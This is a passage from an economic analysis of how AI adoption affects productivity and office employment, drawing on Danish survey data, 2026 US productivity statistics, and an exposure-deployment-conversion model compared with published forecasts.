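Chatbots also created work. Between 8% and 18% of Danish users had new tasks because of them, depending on what their employer did. About 26% of these tasks were integrating AI into the workplace. This is the kind of investment the J-curve describes, and it should eventually end. Another 35% were checking the AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Checking continues as long as the AI makes mistakes and builds nothing for the future, so part of the early work may never lead to a later gain.

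The Danish data also weaken the case that AI explains the fall in junior hiring. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the American payroll records, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces adopting chatbots were not responsible for the decline. Firms might have stopped hiring juniors because they expected to use AI later, in which case their current use would be a poor guide to AI's effect on hiring. The data also end before agents could do much office work.

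### American productivity in late 2026

Productivity is growing faster than before the pandemic, but economists disagree about how much AI contributes. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate, an annual rate of 3.6%. On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Quarterly estimates that can change by 1.3 points in a month are a poor basis for conclusions about AI. Growth over the full year was 2.4%.

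Since late 2019, output per hour has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. After almost seven years, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been had it grown 1.5% a year.

Little of this productivity improvement seems to come from AI. In Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report from July, the Harvard economist Jason Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, which would be a tenth of the improvement. Even if firms had turned all of AI's contribution into job cuts, they would have cut about one job in 200.

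Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect has been small so far. They think the pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so Sichel's explanation for computers may apply here too. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

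In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". He writes mainly about the construction of data centers, which he estimates has raised GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, so the effect on American output is much smaller than the spending. Because the 0.3% comes from building and equipping data centers, whether or not offices use them, it is not evidence about office productivity.

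Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Early in 2026 he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and saw this as a sign that the gains from AI were arriving (quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*). The official figure for 2025 was 2.2%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. His argument rested on output having grown strongly while employment had hardly grown. But output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist.

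Other measures are weaker still. Fortune (2026) reports that total factor productivity has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic, so companies may be getting more from each hour mainly because they have more equipment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use the workers and machines they have. Fortune adds that labor productivity also sped up before total factor productivity in the mid-1990s, at the start of a real boom, but that is only one precedent, and CSIS thinks the current data look nothing like it.

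The most encouraging sign comes from the industries that use AI most. Since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishers, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole (St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026)). This fits the Copilot evidence that AI has already changed software work, but we can infer little from it about accounts departments.

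*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of American firms by two Federal Reserve banks, found that measured productivity gains from AI were smaller than the gains executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. According to Fortune, the Atlanta Fed attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". Delay may explain the gap, but executives who have paid for AI may also overrate it.

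Furman's description of individual firms resembles the J-curve. Feng reports that Furman divides them into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use AI. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. If those 10% produce a tenth of the country's output, an average gain of only 5% among them would add half a percent to the total, and losses in the first group would offset part of that.

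### Will the delay be shorter this time?

Many factory owners waited for their buildings to wear out before switching to electricity, whereas a company can rent AI over the internet. The falling price of AI also removes one of the obstacles that delayed electrification until 1914. A February speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) suggests that businesses may adopt AI much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance, although only 17% of American businesses reported using it in December 2025.

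Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with the redesign. An agent can convert four formats of supplier records into one, document a procedure by watching clerks carry it out, and write the code that connects to the old ledger. If AI let the five people in the example of the 100-employee company finish in one year instead of two, output would still fall to $9.5 million in year 1, but it would reach $10.3 million in year 2, a year earlier. The company would recover the lost output in the third year instead of the fifth.

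Rapid improvement in AI could also prolong the dip. A company that divides its work between clerks and a model that can't close the books may have to divide it again when a newer model can. Suppose the company in the example keeps five people on redesign permanently, and half of what they have built becomes obsolete each year. The value of their work then never rises above $1 million, which earns $300,000 a year. Output levels off at $9.8 million, so the company remains less productive than before it started. It would do better to wait until the models change more slowly. A manager could make a good case for waiting, which would also protect the team.

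Much of the rest of the transition depends on people and may not go much faster than it did with computers. Staff have to learn what to check, and auditors have to decide what evidence they accept. Firms seem to have needed five to seven years for this with computers. If AI takes as long, a firm that began seriously in 2025 would see the larger gains between 2030 and 2032. Agents that can work with a firm's existing files and software could shorten that considerably for routine work. Even without such agents, 25 or 40 years looks too long, because those figures include the time it took to make the technology affordable and to replace equipment that still worked.

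### How much of the delay could be political

The company in the example had no office politics, and everyone wanted the redesign to succeed. The company's measured productivity still fell for a year and took three years to rise above its starting level. A delay of that length at a real company is therefore not evidence that managers caused it.

Politics could still be part of the delay. The employees who redesign the work are hard to supervise because nobody measures their output. If five people are still "preparing for AI" in year 5 and the company produces no more than in year 1, the redesign may have failed, or it may have become a way to keep five people employed. The finance director can't tell from the productivity figures which of these happened. She would have to ask what the five have finished, for example whether the supplier records are now in one format and whether the AI agent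 uses them.

The changes that make a technology productive can be the ones managers like least. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers contributed most where employees had more authority over their work, and some of that authority must have come from their superiors. A manager who accepts the software but refuses to hand over decisions could delay the gains while appearing to cooperate.

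In Denmark, firms' age, size and productivity explained almost none of the differences in whether they encouraged people in the same occupation to use chatbots. The differences may instead come from the opinions of whoever was in charge. Organizational politics could play a part, but so could something as incidental as a director reading an enthusiastic article. No study has yet measured how much of the delay in productivity gains comes from obstruction and how much from the time needed to reorganize work.

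Companies may cut jobs before productivity rises. American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI shed workers while their productivity was falling. In an office, a finance director under pressure to show savings could cut posts in year 1, when five people are busy with the redesign and the rest are covering for them. That would leave fewer people to finish the redesign and delay the gains further.

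## How fast substitution could go: a calculation with bounds

A rough calculation shows how many office positions could disappear, and how much politics could change that number:

share of positions removed = exposure × deployment × conversion.

Exposure is the share of white-collar working time that AI could save, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. Deployment is the share of that saveable time in firms that regularly use AI for the work. Conversion is the share of the saved time that those firms turn into fewer positions.

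AI could do half of the accounts team's work, but checking would take 40% of the time now spent on that half, so exposure in this sense was 30%. With deployment of 50% and conversion of a third, the result is 30% × 50% × 33% = 5%, or one person in 20.

### Which factors politics can change

The shares multiply because each applies only to what remains after the previous one. If politics lowers deployment by a fifth and conversion by half, job losses are 40% of what they would otherwise be (0.8 × 0.5).

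Politics doesn't change what AI can do, though a manager can influence what a director believes it can do. Politics lowers deployment when a manager asks for another quarter of testing, and it lowers conversion when the manager finds new duties for the saved hours. It can also raise conversion, even above 100%. When the finance director cut five posts although AI had saved only three posts' worth of work, conversion was 167% until she had to hire people back.

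Multiplying the average time AI could save by the average rate of deployment gives too low an estimate if the firms that use AI most also have the most exposed work. Suppose AI could save 60% of the time in half of all office work, and firms deploy it for 80% of that work. In the other half, the potential saving and the deployment rate are both 20%. The average potential saving is then 40% and the average deployment rate is 50%, which multiply to 20%, but the actual saving is 26% of all office time.

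### Three cases over five years

The following cases are illustrations, not forecasts. In the first two, AI is equally capable and equally widely used, but firms in the second turn twice as much of the saved time into job cuts.

| Case | Exposure | Deployment | Conversion | Positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms keep most of their staff | 40% | 50% | 15% | 3% |
| Firms cut somewhat more | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |
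| Strong AI and determined firms | 70% | 80% | 70% | 39% |

Conversion makes the most difference. Raising one input at a time from the 6% case gives 10.5% with exposure at 70%, 9.6% with deployment at 80%, and 14% with conversion at 70%.

Politics also matters more as AI improves. With exposure of 40% and deployment of 50%, raising conversion from 15% to 70% increases the share of removed positions by 11 percentage points, from 3% to 14%. With exposure of 70% and deployment of 80%, the same change increases it by 31 points, from 8% to 39%.

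### Replacing the guesses with measurements

The best inputs come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030. It covers "cognitive occupations", which employ 62% of American workers and include teachers, nurses and sales staff as well as office workers. In late 2025, people were using Claude substantially for tasks that made up about 22% of working time in these occupations, with tasks where it only assisted counted at half weight. About 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. But those firms used it for few tasks, and not every time they did those tasks, so Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in only 10% of that exposed work in mid-2026.

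Multiplying 22% by 10% gives 2.2%. Firms would have cut 2.2% of positions if they had converted all of that work into job cuts, and about 0.7% if they had converted 30% of it. The small job losses of 2026 are therefore about what one would expect without office politics.

Estimates of future exposure vary with what they count. McKinsey estimated in 2023 that technology could in theory automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time. McKinsey (2024) estimated that 30% of American working hours could be automated by 2030. Neither figure subtracts all the time people would spend checking the AI, so both are probably too high for this calculation.

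Nobody has measured well how often delegating tasks to AI leads employers to cut roles. In about half of the use of Claude's chat service, and three quarters of its use through other companies' software, people appear to delegate a task instead of working on it with the AI. But an employer can keep someone who delegates half their work.

Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out office politics, so it can at least show how low conversion might be for other reasons. They assume that firms employ only as many people as they need at current wages. The last column below divides the fall in employment by the increase in the share of work done with AI since mid-2026.

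| Scenario for the start of 2030 | Exposure | Deployment | Fall in cognitive employment | Implied conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 32% | 20% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Substantial | 48% | 40% | 3.9% | 23% |
| Extreme | 80% | 60% | 21.5% | 47% |

Conversion is low in the first two scenarios even though no manager protects anyone's job. Some AI use helps employees without replacing them, and AI also creates new tasks for people. Most importantly, the economy grows, and many displaced people find other cognitive work. In the substantial scenario, about 60% of the tasks left for people are still cognitive. This measure of conversion includes growth in demand, so it is lower than it would be for a firm whose output stayed the same. Even so, a future finding that offices have cut staff by only a fifth of the work AI has taken on would not show that managers are obstructing cuts.

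### What a one-year delay is worth

Politics can delay deployment without stopping it. Korinek and colleagues assume that deployment follows an S-shaped curve,

*d* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date at which deployment reaches 50%, and *κ* sets the speed. In the substantial scenario, deployment rises from 10% in mid-2026 to 40% at the start of 2030, which makes *κ* about 0.51 and puts *t*₀ in late 2030.

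If resistance set every firm back by a year, deployment at the start of 2030 would be 29% instead of 40%. With exposure and conversion unchanged, total job losses by then would be over a quarter smaller. Deployment would still reach 40% a year later. Low conversion can last much longer than that delay, because a manager who has found new duties for staff doesn't have to let those employees go when the software improves.

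### The limit set by turnover

If firms avoid dismissals, they can't shrink faster than people leave. The 1,000-person department with 12% annual turnover could shrink by 47% in five years if it hired nobody, but by only 27% if it replaced half the people who left.

The limit is lower for office work as a whole, because a clerk who moves to another company's accounts team reduces the first team but not the total number of clerks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs for unemployment each month in normal times, or about 7% a year. If no firm replaced them, cognitive employment would fall by 32% in five years. Retirements would add to that. But if the chance of finding a job halved, the model's quit rate would fall to about 0.46% a month and the five-year limit to 24%.

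The 3% and 6% cases are so far below these limits that a ban on dismissals would hardly slow them. In September 2026, American employers made 5.4 million hires and 1.6 million layoffs (1% of payrolls), according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That implies about 160 million employees, of whom about 100 million would be in cognitive occupations. Removing 6% of those positions over five years means 100,000 fewer a month, which is less than 2% of all hiring and could easily go unnoticed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may already be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

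In the 39% case, staff must shrink by 9.4% a year, more than the 7% who leave for unemployment. Smaller total cuts can also require dismissals if they happen quickly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all of the effect comes after 2027. If the whole 21.5% fall came in 2028 and 2029, employment would shrink by about 11% a year, and a ban on dismissals would delay substitution.

### The limit set by new firms

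Even if existing firms refused to use AI to cut jobs, office employment could still fall as new firms took their customers. If new firms took 3% of the remaining business each year, roughly the share of employment in firms in their first year, they would have 14% after five years. Using the exposure and conversion rates from the 39% case, a new firm that used AI for everything it could would need 49% fewer office staff (70% × 70%). Total office employment would then fall by about 7%, or by about 4% if 40% of the business went back to older firms when start-ups failed.

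Even if every existing firm refused to replace any roles with AI, job losses over five years would still be between 4% and 7%, instead of 39%. This assumes that existing firms shrink when they lose customers, and that start-ups replace whole companies rather than single departments.

### When politics delays job losses but not growth

A firm that keeps its staff can still produce more if they do something useful with the time AI saves. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, and AI could free 10% of their time. The last column of the table adds the output of any dismissed employees, assuming they find new jobs as productive as their old ones.

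| What the company does | Posts | Company's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts ten posts | 90 | $10 million | $11 million |
| Keeps everyone and uses the time equally well | 100 | $11 million | $11 million |
| Keeps everyone and uses the time half as well | 100 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Keeps everyone on useless work | 100 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Keeps the AI out | 100 | $10 million | $10 million |

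If the manager protects jobs by finding worthwhile work, politics delays job losses but not growth. If the manager keeps the AI out or has the staff write reports that nobody reads, politics delays both. Keeping people can raise output sooner than dismissing them. In an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults by Korinek and colleagues, the median respondent expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. If the ten dismissed employees took that long, total output in the first year would be only $10.3 million.

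Economists often estimate the effect on the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, which says that a cost saving in one activity raises total productivity roughly in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. For AI, Korinek and colleagues write the gain in total factor productivity as approximately

labor's share of income × exposure × deployment × saving per task.

In the substantial scenario, where AI affects 30% of all work in the economy, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%. The 0.45 is the saving per task in logarithms, which means a task costs about 36% less. The formula omits conversion because the gain is the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps one. Deployment is one of its factors, so keeping AI out lowers productivity directly.

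The formula assumes that someone uses the saved time well. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimates that generative AI could add 0.1% to 0.6% a year to labor productivity through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt it and whether workers' time goes to other activities. Most AI users in the Danish survey put the time they saved into other tasks, but the value of those tasks is unknown.

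Keeping staff could also reduce growth somewhat, because firms that use AI only to assist their existing staff might invest less in equipment. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3%, far more than total factor productivity, partly because firms invest in the computers and other equipment that do the automated work.

### Forecasts of productivity

Published forecasts differ widely, even when they use nearly the same formula. The best-known low estimate is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), which puts the gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, traces this estimate to two inputs. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, and using it is worthwhile for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. A 0.66% gain then requires an average saving of about 14% on these tasks, once other costs are included.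 According to the critique, this calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) also starts with about 20% of tasks but forecasts a productivity gain of 20% over ten years, 30 times as much. It assumes that firms use AI for all of those tasks and that models keep improving, raising productivity by an average of 175% per task. Since labor accounts for 57% of costs, the total gain is 19.9% × 175% × 57%. The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much of the exposed work firms will profitably give to AI and how good the AI will become, since both start with a similar share of tasks.

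McKinsey's 2023 estimates were the highest of the mainstream forecasts. It estimated that automation, combined with all other technologies, could add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and that firms might automate half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060. The second range spans 30 years because McKinsey allowed for slow adoption. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and is closer to his estimate, projecting a GDP gain of 1.5% by 2035.

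According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the highest forecasts assume that AI will match people in every area and then improve itself, while the lowest assume gradual gains, held back by slow adoption and limited demand.

### Forecasts of employment

Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Slower hiring would lower employment by another 3%. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. In June, Briggs had described the 9% as 15 million workers over a decade. If all of them were among the 100 million in cognitive occupations, this would be 15% of those jobs in ten years, or about 7% in five if the losses came evenly, which is close to the 6% case.

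In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that by 2035 automation will remove work equivalent to about 36 million American jobs and growth will add more than 40 million. Between 6 and 16 million workers would have to change occupation, depending on how fast firms automate and how much that reduces their need for staff. They assume that automating work does not remove jobs one for one, which allows for something like conversion, but they don't say how much of it is political.

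The 69 economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expected less disruption. They predicted GDP growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, close to its recent rate. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.3%, with unemployment at 6% and the share of adults in the labor force falling from 62.6% to 59%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). But a majority expected employment of general and keyboard clerks to fall by 2030, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

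The survey's scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it. Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider that regulation, social norms or difficult integration might delay its use, and many economists mentioned slow adoption in their reasoning. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expect AI to progress at different rates. For the calculation, this means that people who agree about exposure can still expect very different outcomes.

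The American adults surveyed in August expected more change. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment by 2030. Amodei's forecast is at the other extreme, with half of entry-level white-collar jobs potentially disappearing. For that to happen if exposure and deployment in those jobs both reached 80%, conversion would have to be 78%.

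None of these forecasts models managers who protect their staff. Korinek and colleagues come closest to separating the causes of delay, because they use a separate number for deployment, which readers can change in Anthropic's online version. But they assume that firms cut surplus staff without internal resistance. The political writer Richard Hanania discusses managers' motives in a November essay that Lichtenberg describes. He lists eight reasons to keep an employee whose reports AI could write, including having someone to share the blame and avoiding the guilt of cutting jobs. He doesn't estimate how many jobs these motives would save.

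### What the calculation leaves out

New tasks and growing demand would reduce the net loss of office jobs. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that between 1987 and 2017 the American economy created about one new task for every two it automated. If the people doing new tasks came from the same occupations, a gross loss of 6% would become a net loss of about 3%. Demand for the old tasks could also grow as they become cheaper.

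A recession would probably increase job losses. Briggs examined 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies and found that employment in them fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If that pattern held for AI, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would reduce employment in the most affected occupations by about another 12%. This would appear in the calculation as higher conversion.

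Regulation could affect all three factors. A rule requiring a person to approve every payment would add checking time and so lower exposure. A ban on using AI for certain decisions would lower deployment, and a requirement to consult staff before dismissals could delay conversion.

The cases also hold exposure constant for five years, although better models will raise it. As AI saves more time, firms can cut more positions even if they turn the same small share of that time into cuts every year. If exposure in the 3% case rose from 40% to 80%, with deployment still at 50% and conversion at 15%, the loss would be 6%, the same as if conversion had doubled.
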